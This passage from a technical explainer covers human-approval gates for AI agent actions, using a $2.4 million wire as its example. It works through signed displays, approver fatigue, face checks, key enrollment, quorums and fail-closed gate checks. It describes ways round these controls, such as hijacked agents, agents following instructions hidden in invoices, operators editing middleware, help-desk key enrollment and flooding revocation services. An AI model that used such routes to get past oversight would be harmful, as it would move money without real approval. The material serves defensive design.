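The app puts this digest in the context, so the controller's signature covers it, and somebody keeps the content itself as evidence. In one version of the profile, the verifier hashes the kept content and compares the result with the signed digest. In another, the signing app makes its own signed statement about the display. The verifier works out from the action record what the screen should have shown, compares the digests, and checks the app's signature with a key that the verifier obtained independently. The bank decides which kinds of evidence it accepts, and if the evidence fails, the verifier must give one of three reasons:

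| Refusal reason | What went wrong | Example for the wire |
|---|---|---|
| display-unbound | The policy requires evidence of the display, and the verifier received none that it accepts | The operator sends the signed order without any record of the screen |
| display-mismatch | The display or the action doesn't match what the verifier recomputes | The display record names the supplier's account, but the signed order names another |
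| display-untrusted | The evidence is malformed or of an unknown kind, or only a key that the verifier hasn't chosen to trust vouches for it | The operator signs the display record with a key that the bank has never seen |

If the evidence passes, the bank knows which content the trusted software associated with this exact order. Schrock adds that the content may never have reached the screen and that the controller may not have understood it.

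The profile wouldn't necessarily have stopped a theft like Bybit's. A malicious page could display the routine transfer but put in the context the digest of an accurate description of the fraudulent one. The verifier would find no mismatch, because the same page produced both the display and the digest. Display evidence is more useful in a dispute between honest parties. If the controller says the screen never showed the account number, the retained content can establish whether the app was supposed to show it.

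For high-value payments, Schrock also requires the company to register its display templates with the policy. The policy digest in the context then covers the templates, so an operator can't switch unnoticed to a layout that omits the beneficiary. A reviewer with the template and the action record can reproduce the screen as it should have looked.

### Showing the transaction somewhere else

For payments above a threshold the company chooses, Schrock requires a second display that the operator doesn't control. The bank could send the amount and the account number to the controller's phone through its own app. If the approval platform showed the supplier's account and the bank's app showed the thief's, the controller could notice the difference. A thief would need to alter both displays to hide the change.

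The second display has to get its description of the action from an independent source. Bybit's signers had separate devices but took the description of the transaction from the same source. For the wire, the bank's app should read the details from the payment order that the bank is about to execute. If it displayed a message from the platform instead, it would repeat any false details in that message.

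Two accurate displays still don't help if the agent copied the account number from a fraudulent invoice, because both will show the thief's account. A warning that the supplier's account number has changed since the last payment would be more useful than a second display. The warning should come from the company's payment history rather than from the agent, which has already accepted the invoice as genuine.

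When the same device displays and signs a transaction, the approver doesn't have to rely on the web page to see what is being signed. Rivas and colleagues argue that a hardware wallet with a readable display can help even when an attacker has full control of the signer's computer. Making the display readable is difficult. Bybit's wallet used the EIP-712 standard, which lets a device show a request as named fields but provides no way to explain an instruction nested inside another. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, built only for the transfers Bybit needed, might have let the devices show each transaction in terms a person could check.

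By comparison, a wire order is easy to display, because the amount, currency and beneficiary account fit on a very small screen. But the security keys that companies commonly buy for passkeys have no screen. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which makes such keys, claims that they provide "cryptographic proof of human intent". A touch shows that somebody was present when the key signed, but what that person intended depends on what the computer was displaying.

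The browser can also serve as the trusted display. Gervais describes Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard in which the browser itself shows the payment details. The bank then compares the signed payment data with the transaction it expects, so it can detect a merchant that gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser. The controller still has to trust the browser and the computer it runs on, but not each web page that asks for a signature. The standard is for payments and would need adapting for other agent actions.

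### Do approvers notice a changed detail?

All these displays work only if the approver reads them. Gervais reports that NIST's current authentication guidelines no longer accept phone prompts that ask people to compare two codes and then tap "approve", because people may approve without comparing. Comparing a payment order with a supplier's file is harder than comparing two short codes, so a second screen that shows the account number above an "approve" button may well have the same weakness. The company could instead make the controller type the last few digits of the account number from the supplier's file. That takes longer, but the controller can't do it without opening the file.

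In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported that language models acting as approvers refused 98% of bad requests when shown the exact action, compared with 30% when shown the agent's own description. This is a good reason to build displays from the action record. But because the approvers weren't people, the result doesn't predict how well a human controller would judge the twentieth request of the day.

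A company can test whether its own staff understand what they approve. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, proposes a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes an important term. The company records whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the original approval, and whether administrators can later reconstruct what happened. It should report these results separately, because the system may block an altered purchase even when no employee spots the change. In that case, the approval was correctly bound to the original terms, but the screen failed to make the change clear to employees.

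Schrock recommends similar drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen doesn't match the signed record. A controller who fails the drill has signed a false order, so the company should give the drill an audience address that no bank accepts, to prevent anyone from using the signature.

A few drills say less than they seem to. Suppose the controller catches all ten altered orders. If m is the controller's true chance of missing one, the probability of a perfect score is

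(1 − m)¹⁰

which falls to 5% only when m reaches about 0.26. A perfect score in ten drills is therefore still compatible with missing one false order in four. After 30 drills without a miss, the same calculation gives a limit of just under 10%. Those figures assume that the controller is as attentive on an ordinary day as during a drill, which is generous if everyone knows that it's drill week.

### Approval fatigue

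AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing the agent only where human judgment changes the outcome, and giving reviewers enough context to decide. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, calls this danger "consent exhaustion" in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

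Schrock likewise advises companies to reserve EP signatures for rare, high-risk actions and to handle the rest with thresholds, lists of permitted payees, and limits on how quickly an agent may act.

Schrock suggests looking at how long approvers take to sign to find out whether they are still paying attention. In the wire example, the platform issues the context at 17:21:05 and the controller signs at 17:24:40. Those three minutes and 35 seconds are long enough to open the invoice and check the account number. If most of the controller's approvals take a few minutes but several on a Friday afternoon take four seconds each, the controller almost certainly didn't check the Friday orders.

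A long delay is weaker evidence, since the phone may have been in the controller's pocket for most of that time. The times also come from the platform. Schrock's format puts the signing time next to the signature, outside the context that the controller signs, so an operator could record a four-second approval as a four-minute one without invalidating the signature. A company may be content to trust the platform's times when monitoring its own staff, but in a dispute with the operator it would want times from another source, such as the bank's app.

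The refusal rate is another possible warning sign. According to Schrock, a gate that never refuses anything is either very well filtered before requests reach it or a formality. With few requests, though, it is hard to tell which. Suppose one wire request in 500 is wrong and the controller handles 240 a year. Even a controller who catches every error has a good chance of refusing nothing all year:

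(499/500)²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.62

The company should therefore expect a year without refusals both from a perfect controller and from one who approves everything unread. Keeping approvals rare helps the controller stay attentive but leaves less data for judging that attention. Drills can supply more data, because the company knows which requests it planted are wrong. A high refusal rate doesn't prove careful reading either. The controller may be refusing everything that arrives after five o'clock, or the agent may be proposing many obviously bad payments.

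### Proof that a person was present

Some vendors are working on a different part of the problem, proving that a living person gave the approval. iProov, a company that sells face verification, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September 2026. Biometric Update's *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes it as a way to bind a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. The specification is experimental and doesn't prescribe how the provider establishes presence. iProov released it as open source, with test data and a partial implementation, and invited others to build their own versions.

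In October, iProov launched a commercial service based on HAPS. When a company's policy requires a person's approval, the system holds the agent's action and calls the service, which shows the named approver the exact action and its scope. If the approver agrees, they complete a face check. iProov then issues a signed credential that can be used only once and only for that action. If someone changes the amount or the destination, the credential no longer matches and the system blocks the action.

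This would help with the wire because iProov's service displays the order, so the controller wouldn't have to rely only on the operator's screen. But iProov also runs the face check and issues the credential. A bank that accepts the credential is trusting iProov's statement that the controller saw the order and approved it, whereas in Schrock's strongest class the controller's own device signs. A company could ask for both the credential and the device's signature.

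iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, argues that the face check keeps agents from approving their own requests, because "agents will never have faces". A thief with a convincing fake video might not need one. The Yubico manager in TechRadar warns that criminals use deepfakes against facial checks on phones, though Yubico sells a competing method. Gervais notes more generally that somebody could replay or inject a matching face image unless the system can trust how the camera captured it.

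Even a flawless check answers a narrower question than the one in a dispute. Gervais separates several kinds of evidence that products often run together:

- In WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, a test of user presence shows only that somebody interacted with the device, usually by touching it.
- User verification shows that the person passed a PIN, password or biometric check, but not which one.
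- Liveness detection concerns whether a face or fingerprint sample came from a living person at that moment.

Authenticating the approver doesn't show what they agreed to. A phone's camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else, so NIST requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button, before a face match counts as an intention to log in. Even then, intending to log in doesn't establish that the person meant to send $2.4 million to a particular account.

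HAPS and EP both partly close this gap by tying each approval to one action, so changing the action afterwards invalidates the approval. But if the agent changes the action before the approver sees it, the approval is valid for the altered action, and only careful reading by the approver can stop it.

A company that adopts face checks must also decide what happens when one fails. According to Gervais, NIST's guidelines require an alternative that doesn't use biometrics, and the alternative needs controls suited to the same action. If a four-digit PIN can release the wire whenever the camera isn't working, a thief who knows the PIN can avoid the face check by reporting a broken camera. The receipt should record which method the controller used, so that a bank or a reviewer doesn't mistake one for the other.

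## How does a verifier know whose key signed?

When the bank verifies the signature on the $2.4 million wire, it learns that a particular private key signed the order. The bank relies on an enrollment record to connect that key to the controller. Somebody created that record by entering the controller's name next to the matching public key. Anyone who controls these records can add a fake approver without breaking any cryptography.

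An EP receipt names the approver only by an identifier such as "jchen-controller". Schrock leaves it to the company, or an identity service it uses, to make sure that this identifier belongs to Jordan Chen. *EP Architecture* (2026) mentions a separate profile for linking keys to named people but describes it as work in progress.

### Enrolling the controller

Enrollment starts with an identity check, because otherwise anyone who could reach the enrollment page could register as the controller. In a small company, a colleague who knows the controller might watch the registration. A bank that has never met either of them may want evidence it can inspect later. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes a signed statement that an issuer has checked a living, identified person with biometrics. The statement contains only a reference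 to the person, some details of the check, and a random value that identifies one enrollment, with no face images or fingerprint data. The random value stops anyone from reusing the controller's January check to enroll a different phone in June. As Zagarella notes, the statement is only as strong as its issuer's practices, so the bank would be trusting the issuer's checks instead of the company's.

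The controller's phone generates the key pair and shares only the public key. If the operator generated the pair and sent it to the phone, the operator could keep a copy of the private key and sign later wires without the controller.

The phone or security key should also supply the manufacturer's attestation that the new key is in genuine hardware, so that nobody can enroll a key stored on a server as class A. WebAuthn devices supply an attestation only when they create a key, so if nobody saves it during enrollment, the controller has to enroll a new key to get one. An attestation identifies the type of device but not its owner, so a thief's own security key would also pass this check.

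The person enrolling the new key should then use it to sign a fresh challenge, to prove that they have the private key. *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), a rival draft format, requires this proof. Without it, an administrator could paste the treasurer's public key under the controller's name, by mistake or on purpose. The challenge should include the controller's identifier, or somebody could reuse the treasurer's proof.

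Finally, an administrator enters the key in the directory, and a second party signs the new entry. The second signature protects against an administrator who skips the identity check and enrolls a key on their own phone, with a genuine attestation. The second party has to confirm the enrollment with the controller before signing, because signing whatever the administrator sends would not prevent this.

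### EP's key directory

In EP, each directory entry contains the approver's identifier, roles, and public key, along with the key's custody class and validity dates. The entries form a Merkle tree, and the company signs and publishes the root digest, which covers all of them. Each receipt includes proof that the controller's entry is in the tree. The bank only has to obtain the directory's public key in advance, and can then check the controller's entry without contacting anyone.

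The proof shows that the entry is in the directory, but not that it is the only one under the controller's name. If somebody has added a fake entry alongside the real one, signatures from either key will verify, and the bank can't detect this from a single receipt. The company should regularly ask each approver whether they recognize every key listed under their name in the directory.

Schrock requires the organization to sign the directory with a key it controls, preferably one held in hardware. Otherwise the operator could enroll its own key under the controller's name, which Schrock calls "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it".

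An organization-held key also helps the bank in a dispute. The company is the party most likely to deny that the controller approved the wire, so its own signature on the controller's entry is strong evidence against the company. If the operator had signed the entry, the company could claim it had never enrolled the key listed there, and the bank would have trouble proving otherwise.

A company may still pay the operator to run the directory, but a company administrator or a group of already enrolled approvers must then also sign every new entry, and the receipt must include that signature. A directory that only the operator signs counts as the operator's assertion, even for class A keys, because the bank has only the operator's word for whose hardware holds the key.

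Kumaresan is stricter and requires every entry to be confirmed with a key that belongs to the organization and is separate from the coordinating service's key. A compromised service could forge receipts in the first version of counter-sign, so verifiers for the current version must reject receipts from the first.

An administrator with sole access to an organization-held key could enroll a fake controller, so using the key should require two people.

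Schrock proposes a rule about operator-signed directories but acknowledges that the reference software doesn't apply it, that no published test case covers it, and that the project's formal models leave out the directory. A bank that installed the software today would have to find out who holds the directory key and apply the rule itself.

### Where the bank gets its keys

The bank still needs a trustworthy copy of the directory key, or some other way to link the controller's key to the controller. The bank relies on different people under each option in the table.

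| Source | Whom the bank trusts | Does the check work offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys pinned in advance | Whoever supplied the keys, and whoever can edit the bank's list | Yes |
| Certificate authority | The authority, and anyone it allows to issue certificates | Yes, if the receipt includes the certificates, but the bank can't see later revocations |
| Keys at a web domain | Whoever controls the domain and its server, and the authorities that certify websites | Only with a saved copy |
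| Verifiable credential | The issuer, usually the approver's employer | Yes, if the bank already has the issuer's key, but it can't see later revocations |
| Short-lived certificate (Sigstore) | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and its log | Yes, with the saved certificate and log proof |

Pinning means the bank stores a key it received beforehand, for example when the company opened its account. The drawback is that the bank has to keep its stored keys up to date. Figuera notes that Signet, another receipt system, keeps its trusted keys in a JSON file that somebody edits by hand. That works for a few keys, but a bank with thousands of corporate customers wouldn't want to edit a file every time an approver got a new phone. If it pins each company's directory key instead, it maintains only one key per customer.

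A certificate authority signs certificates that link names to keys, and one authority can serve many organizations. This helps a bank check a key from a company it has never dealt with. But if the authority makes a mistake, every bank that trusts it may accept an impostor as the company's controller. The authority may also have confirmed that someone is named Jordan Chen without knowing whether the company lets Chen approve wires.

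A company can also publish keys at a web address under its own domain, as some recent drafts describe for software agents. *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026) mentions self-hosted agents that publish their own key files. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a file in which an agent lists its identity, purpose and keys. Publishing a company's directory key this way would be easy, but a reviewer who visited the address in December would find December's keys, which may differ from June's. A copy that the bank saved in June proves little to anyone else, because a secure web connection protects the page with a secret that both sides share, so either side could have made up the contents. The company should therefore sign the file and archive dated versions.

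A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder keeps and shows to others. The company could issue one to the controller that lists the controller's key and role, and the controller could attach it to each receipt. The bank would still need a way to get the company's issuing key. The credential format also doesn't determine who signs. According to Figuera, the Agent Receipts specification uses verifiable credentials, but the agent platform signs them.

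Sigstore lets software developers sign their programs without keeping long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and their computer generates a temporary key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account's email address. The signer's software signs the program, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. The log's timestamp shows that the signature existed before the certificate expired, so a verifier can still accept it years later.

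With this method, the controller has no key to lose, but the approval is only as secure as the login. An administrator who can reset the controller's password could sign as the controller. The public log would also reveal the controller's email address and the time of each approval. For the wire, pinning the company's directory key is simpler because the bank and the company already have a contract. It also keeps the signing key on the controller's own device.

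If the bank signs its responses, the company also needs a way to know that the key is the bank's. In Sello, the agent's owner checks each service's signature against a registry of service identities, so the owner has to trust whoever keeps the registry.

### Passkeys, lost phones and departing staff

A passkey can be device-bound or synced. A device-bound key never leaves the phone or security key that created it. With a synced passkey, a provider such as Apple or Google copies the private key to the owner's other devices. NIST's authentication guideline (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025) permits synced passkeys under certain conditions at AAL2, the second of its three assurance levels, but prohibits them at AAL3, the highest, because a synced key can leave the device.

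EP's class A is for device-bound keys, but many phones create synced passkeys by default. Somebody who took over the controller's Apple or Google account might be able to restore a synced key on another phone. Newer versions of WebAuthn include a flag in the signed data that shows whether a passkey can sync. A receipt keeps this data, so the bank can check the flag. Schrock's draft cites an older version of WebAuthn that lacks the flag, so a bank that insists on device-bound keys should put that requirement in its contract.

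Synced passkeys do make it easier to recover from a lost phone, whereas a device-bound key is permanently lost with the phone. NIST recommends encouraging people to keep at least two separate means of authentication. The controller could enroll a spare security key on the same day as the phone and keep the spare in the office safe. The directory should list both keys under the same identifier so they count as one approver.

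A controller without a spare has to enroll again, and a thief could exploit this by calling the IT help desk, posing as the controller and asking to register a new phone. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack* (2025) argues that NIST's guideline has a similar weakness. The guideline lets someone who has logged in at AAL1, where a password can be enough, add a new AAL2 or AAL3 authenticator to the account. A thief with only the controller's password could then add their own hardware key, and the receipts would show class A signatures.

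To prevent this, the company should accept a new key only if an existing key of the same class signs the request, or if the controller repeats the whole enrollment. It could also notify the controller and make the new key valid only from the next day, which leaves time to object. NIST recommends recording the source of such a request, for example the IP address or device. From that record, a reviewer could discover six months later that somebody had enrolled the controller's new key from an unfamiliar computer an hour before the wire.

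When the controller leaves the company, the key's directory entry needs an end date no later than the last working day. A key on the controller's personal phone can still produce mathematically valid signatures after the company collects the office laptop. The company shouldn't delete the entry, because reviewers need it to check old receipts. If the controller moves to sales instead, the key may remain valid, but the treasury role must end.

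Some companies give a whole team one account, perhaps with a security key kept in a drawer. A signature from that key shows only that somebody with access to the drawer approved the wire transfer. It is better to enroll each person with their own key and give them all the same role in the directory. The policy can then accept anyone with that role, and the receipt still identifies the signer. Schrock permits a role as the approver in the lower assurance classes if a named person holds that role when the decision is made. The company then needs a reliable record of who was on duty.

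### Requiring several approvers

Under an m-of-n policy, an action needs approval from m of n eligible people. For example, a company could require any two of the controller, the treasurer and the chief financial officer. Suppose that a thief has a 1% chance of controlling any one approver's key, independently of the others. Writing p for that chance, the thief's chance of getting enough signatures is

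2-of-2: p² = 0.01%

2-of-3: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%

The 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 policies both carry far less risk than the 1% for a single approver. If each person is available 90% of the time, the 2-of-2 policy can approve a payment 81% of the time and the 2-of-3 policy about 97%. The third approver therefore adds little risk and prevents most of the delays. But these risk figures are wrong if one help desk can enroll new keys for all three approvers, because a thief then has to fool only the help desk.

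*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) lists the checks that a multi-party approval must pass. Every signer must be on the policy's list in the correct role, and none may be the initiator. By default, all requests to approvers must have issue times within 15 minutes of the first. The verifier also checks separately that no two approvers share an identifier and that no two share a key. The key check catches someone who has enrolled one phone under two names. But a person with two names and two phones passes both checks, and only the identity check at enrollment can prevent that. A policy can also switch off the identifier check, and one person might then count twice by signing with two keys, such as a phone and a spare key.

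The bank must get the list of eligible approvers from the company's policy, which it obtains separately from the receipt. In counter-sign, the agent's signed request names the permitted approvers and how many must sign. A hijacked agent could name one inattentive junior employee who has a properly enrolled key. Kumaresan leaves policy decisions to other software, so a bank using counter-sign would need to compare the agent's list with the company's rules.

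Some policies also require a fixed order, such as the treasurer first and the controller second. In earlier versions of EP-QUORUM, the controller's context included a digest of the treasurer's context. This didn't prove the order, because a platform could prepare both contexts in advance and have the controller sign first. In September 2026, Schrock replaced it with a digest of the treasurer's completed approval, including the signature:

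link = SHA-256(label, 0, Canonical(treasurer's signed approval))

The controller's context includes this link, so the controller can't sign that context until the treasurer's signature exists. The link doesn't show when either of them signed or whether the controller looked at the treasurer's decision. Schrock claims no formal proof for the new method, and the three verifiers tested on it come from the same project.

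No such policy can stop enough approvers from conspiring, or a criminal from threatening all of them, though the receipts would at least name everyone who signed. Adding approvers can weaken the review if each assumes someone else has read the order carefully. Schrock also warns against confusing m-of-n approval with splitting one secret into shares. Recombining the secret shows that enough shares were combined, but not that each holder reviewed the payment.

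### Planned key rotation

Companies also replace keys when nothing has gone wrong, for example because the controller gets a new phone. In EP, the company adds an entry for the new key and puts an end date on the old one:

| Key | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 5 January 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| New phone | 1 September 2026 | No end date yet |

A reviewer who checks the June wire in December uses the old phone's public key, because the issue time in the signed context, 9 June, falls within that key's period. The check fails if the old phone signs a request issued on 10 September, or if the new phone signs a context dated June. Checking old receipts requires only the public key, so the company can wipe the old phone without having to sign them again.

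If the platform issues a request two minutes before the old key expires, a signature from the new phone won't count, so the platform has to issue the request again. The issue time comes from the platform, so a thief with the old private key could sign a new context with a June date. Detecting that requires independent evidence of when the signature was made.

The company will eventually need to replace the directory key too. It can use the old directory key to sign a statement naming the new one, and the bank should confirm the change through a channel it and the company agreed on earlier. The bank should keep the old public key to check the directory proofs in earlier receipts.

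## How should a gate check a receipt before the action runs?

At 17:24:40 the controller signs, and the platform passes the approval to the bank, whose gate must decide whether to release $2.4 million. The gate checks an earlier form of the receipt, which EP defines as the authorization bundle. It contains the action record, the signed context, the controller's signature, proof that the controller's key is in the directory, and any evidence about the display. The gate can't use the finished receipt that a reviewer will read six months later, because that receipt records the approval's use, which hasn't happened yet.

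### The eleven checks

Schrock specifies eleven checks, which the gate must run in order. They fall into five groups:

| Checks | What the bank's gate does | What the gate must get independently |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (1) | Rejects duplicate names, malformed text, and missing or extra fields | The format's rules |
| Digests (2–4) | Recomputes the digests of the action record and the context, and compares the random value for this approval attempt with the registered one | The registered value |
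| Signatures and approvers (5–6) | Verifies the controller's signature and key, and checks that the policy names the controller as an approver and that the controller isn't the initiator | The directory key, the key classes it accepts, the list of approvers |
| Time and audience (7–8) | Checks that the time is between 17:21:05 and 17:36:05 and that the audience is the bank's payment service | A clock, its own identifier |
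| Current status and policy (9–11) | Checks for revocation, verifies any link to another authorization document, and compares the current policy's digest with the signed one | A revocation source, the current policy, the rules for reading the linked document |

The gate must never let the presenter supply anything in the right-hand column. The attempt value is the hardest of these inputs to supply because the bank, or a service it trusts, has to create and register it before the controller signs. The platform must therefore contact one of them before it asks for approval. A bank that only wants to receive finished approvals can't use the bundle as specified.

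The bank must still compare the action record with its own payment order, although none of the numbered checks explicitly requires this. Only check 10 explicitly compares the record with something outside the bundle, and it applies only when the context links to another authorization document. However, Schrock requires implementations to pass a test in which someone presents an approval for one action to authorize a different one.

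Check 11 fails if the policy has changed at all since the approval, even to correct a spelling mistake. If the company edits its wire policy at 17:27, the digest no longer matches, and the gate refuses the wire until the controller signs again under the new version. This should be rare when approvals last fifteen minutes, and a company can avoid it by changing policies outside business hours.

### Satisfied, refuse or indeterminate

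The gate returns one of three results. "Satisfied" means the bundle passed every check. "Refuse" means the gate found something definitely wrong, such as an invalid signature or another bank's identifier in the audience field. "Indeterminate" means the gate couldn't complete a required check, for example because the revocation service didn't respond.

The gate blocks the wire after either a refusal or an indeterminate result. After a refusal, somebody should find out what was wrong. After an indeterminate result, the gate can rerun the checks with the same bundle once the service is back. It has until 17:36:05, 11 minutes and 25 seconds after the controller signed.

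The gate must not count an unanswered query as a pass, because an attacker can often block the answer. Suppose a thief has the controller's phone and PIN, and the company has revoked the key. The thief's signature still verifies. If the gate accepted unanswered queries, the thief could get around the revocation by flooding the revocation service with traffic or cutting the bank's connection to it.

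Software can also fail open by accident. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of the open-source content management system TYPO3, describes a fault in code that resumes an AI agent after approval. If the code couldn't save the approval record, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. A related check, for approvals of an outdated version of the agent's request, existed in only one of the places where reviewers could approve.

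### The cost of failing closed

A gate that fails closed will sometimes hold up a legitimate payment. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Suppose the gate depends on four such services, for revocation, the directory, the policy and the record of used approvals. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is down at a given moment is

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%

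or about 35 hours a year. A company that sends 240 wires a year could expect to have about one of them held up. Usually that costs a few minutes, but a wire that misses the bank's daily deadline may put the company in breach of a contract.

The bank and the company can limit this disruption in advance. They could agree that the gate may use a revocation list up to ten minutes old, which covers short outages but could let a thief use a stolen key for up to ten minutes after the company revokes it. They could also agree on an emergency procedure, in which the treasurer confirms the wire by phone and the bank records an exception. The emergency procedure should be at least as strict as the normal one, since an attacker who can cause an outage can trigger it.

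For a few actions, such as disabling a leaked password, an hour's delay could do more harm than a mistaken approval. The company could write into its policy that these actions don't need a live revocation check. A reviewer can then tell from the signed policy digest that the company chose to skip the check, whereas a gate that silently ignores timeouts leaves no such evidence.

### Two copies of one approval

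Suppose the bank has two payment servers, and copies of the same bundle reach both at once. A thief might have sent the second copy, or the platform might have sent it again after a slow reply.

| Moment | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the bundle: satisfied | Verifies the bundle: satisfied |
| 2 | Looks up the approval: unused | Looks up the approval: unused |
| 3 | Marks it as used | Marks it as used |
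| 4 | Pays $2.4 million | Pays $2.4 million |

The signature can't prevent someone from reusing a copied receipt. Verification depends only on the key, the digest and the signature, so it gives the same result each time, and a copied bundle stays the same after a server acts on the original. The nonce and the attempt value don't help by themselves either, because a gate can detect a repeated random value only if it has a record of the earlier use.

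The servers need a shared store that looks up the approval and marks it as used in a single, indivisible step. In a database, one command can do this:

`UPDATE approvals SET state = 'used' WHERE attempt = 'Q0ND...' AND state = 'approved'`

The database runs the two servers' commands one at a time. It reports one changed row to server A, which then pays. When it runs server B's command, no row matches, so it reports zero changes and server B must refuse. Budgets under a mandate need the same kind of update for their running totals.

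The store prevents reuse only among gates that check it. If the bank runs two data centers whose databases copy changes to each other every few seconds, both could accept the same approval before the next copy. Each approval needs one authoritative store, and a data center that can't reach it should return an indeterminate result. Schrock doesn't claim that EP prevents reuse at a different bank with its own records, so the gate must check the audience.

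### When nobody knows whether the wire went out

If the gate marks the approval as used and sends the order to the payment network but receives no reply, the money may or may not have moved.

The bank should mark the approval as used before it pays. If it paid first and crashed before marking the approval, the approval would still look unused after a restart and could release the $2.4 million wire again. If it marks the approval first, the worst result is a used approval and no payment, which is inconvenient but loses no money.

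Schrock forbids "blind retry" in this situation. The bank should first ask the payment network what happened to the order. Many payment systems also accept a unique identifier with each order and return the original result if the same identifier arrives again. With these systems, the bank can safely resend the order under the same identifier.

The company could still cause a double payment by asking the controller to approve the wire again. The second approval would have a new nonce and a new attempt value, so it would pass all eleven checks, and the store of used approvals would have no record of it. To catch this, the bank also has to track the target, which is wire 8841 in both approvals. It should refuse to release that wire while the outcome of the earlier attempt is unknown.

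### Who can get around the gate?

Even a perfect gate is useless if the payment can take another route. EP defines three classes according to where the gate sits:

| Class | Position of the gate | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution | Inside the system that carries out the action, here the bank's payment system | Only somebody who controls that system |
| Gated middleware | Between the agent and the credential that can move the money | Somebody who can change the middleware's code or use the credential directly |
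| Evidence only | There is no gate | Anyone who can send a payment, including the agent |

Most companies can install middleware today because it doesn't require any change at the bank. It gives good protection against an agent that makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in an invoice, as long as the agent never holds the credential. HYPR's gateway works this way. Middleware gives much less protection in the wire dispute, where the company suspects the operator. If the operator runs the middleware, it can alter the code, send the thief's order and leave the controller's genuine approval untouched in the archive.

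Verified execution removes that possibility because the operator has no control over the bank's payment system. It helps less when the company owns the system that carries out the action. If an agent asks to delete the company's own records, the database administrator can delete them without going through any gate.

In the evidence-only class, the receipts are as genuine as in the other classes and still show what the controller approved, but nothing connects them to the actions that ran. An agent that skipped the approval would leave no receipt, and the company might not notice until somebody compared the receipts with the bank statement.

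Schrock requires each receipt to declare its class and forbids vendors from advertising a stronger class than the one they deployed. The reference software doesn't yet add this declaration to receipts. A vendor could also declare the wrong class, so a buyer should still ask who holds the credential that moves the money.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an open-source package of controls for AI agents, lists "Fail Closed on Errors" among its design decisions. Microsoft says the toolkit decides which actions need human approval by using patterns that the customer configures and a classifier meant to recognize dangerous goals however the agent words them. When the toolkit classifies an action as destructive to data, for example, it blocks the action, sends it to a person or lowers the agent's trust level, depending on the policy. EP's rule for wires above $100,000 is cruder but more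 predictable. A classifier may catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may also miss one, in which case nobody is asked to approve the action.

One of Microsoft's code samples requires two approvals within 30 minutes and then submits an action that deletes user record 12345. The approval count and time limit alone wouldn't stop an approval for that record from being used to delete another. The gate would also have to tie the approval to the record number, as EP does with the action digest. In the sample, the agent's program passes the action to the toolkit, so whoever writes that program may be able to call the deletion tool directly. Whoever can edit the policy files can also change the rules. EP's term for this arrangement is middleware. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) presents the toolkit as a companion to Microsoft's framework for building agents that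 enforces policy while the agent runs.

### Why a satisfied result is not permission

Schrock treats a satisfied result as one input to a decision that someone else makes. The controller's signature shows what the controller wanted at 17:24, but by 17:30 the bank may have frozen the beneficiary's account on suspicion of fraud, or the company may have run out of money. If a valid receipt were enough to authorize the payment, the bank would have to pay despite either problem.

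An authorization server can make the decision instead, and issue a token if it approves. The two-copies problem can occur here too, because two requests with the same bundle could produce two tokens. Schrock therefore requires the server to tie each bundle to one grant in a single step, so that a repeated request can't produce a second usable grant. The server may answer the repeated request with the original grant.

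Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way for the bank to start this process. For the wire transfer it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the payment order to the bank with its ordinary access token.
2. The bank decides that this order needs specific approval. It returns a signed challenge that describes the payment and contains a transaction identifier.
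3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to a client program, which checks the bank's signature and forwards the challenge to the authorization server.
4. The server checks the challenge, works out who must approve and asks that person. The client checks back every few seconds.
5. If the controller approves, the server issues a short-lived token for this transaction. In the draft's example it lasts two minutes.
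6. The agent sends the order again with the new token. The bank checks the token's issuer, audience, expiry, transaction identifier and payment details, and then pays.

The main advantage is that the bank describes the payment. The agent can't show the controller a more reassuring description, because the client and the server must ignore any description from the agent that the bank hasn't signed. But the bank's description has to be complete. The draft's example gives the amount and the recipient's name, "Example Ltd", but not the recipient's account number. A challenge like that for the $2.4 million wire would omit the account number, which is the one detail that somebody changed.

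The draft lets the server decide how to obtain the approval, so the token by itself is only the server's statement that the action was approved. The server could ask the controller for an EP signature and keep the bundle as evidence. The context can include a link to the bank's challenge, which check 10 would verify, though Schrock leaves the link's exact format to separate documents. The draft's single-use requirement is also weaker than EP's. Rosomakho and colleagues recommend single use for high-impact actions but don't require it, and a bank that wants it must keep its own record of used tokens.

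AuthZEN is a standard way for a gate to check with a policy service whether an action is allowed. The *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a response that denies the action but lets the gate request approval. The gate submits a request and receives a handle, which it can use to check the request's status days later, even after a restart. Once somebody approves, the gate sends the original query again with the approval included. The service applies its current policy and may still deny the action.

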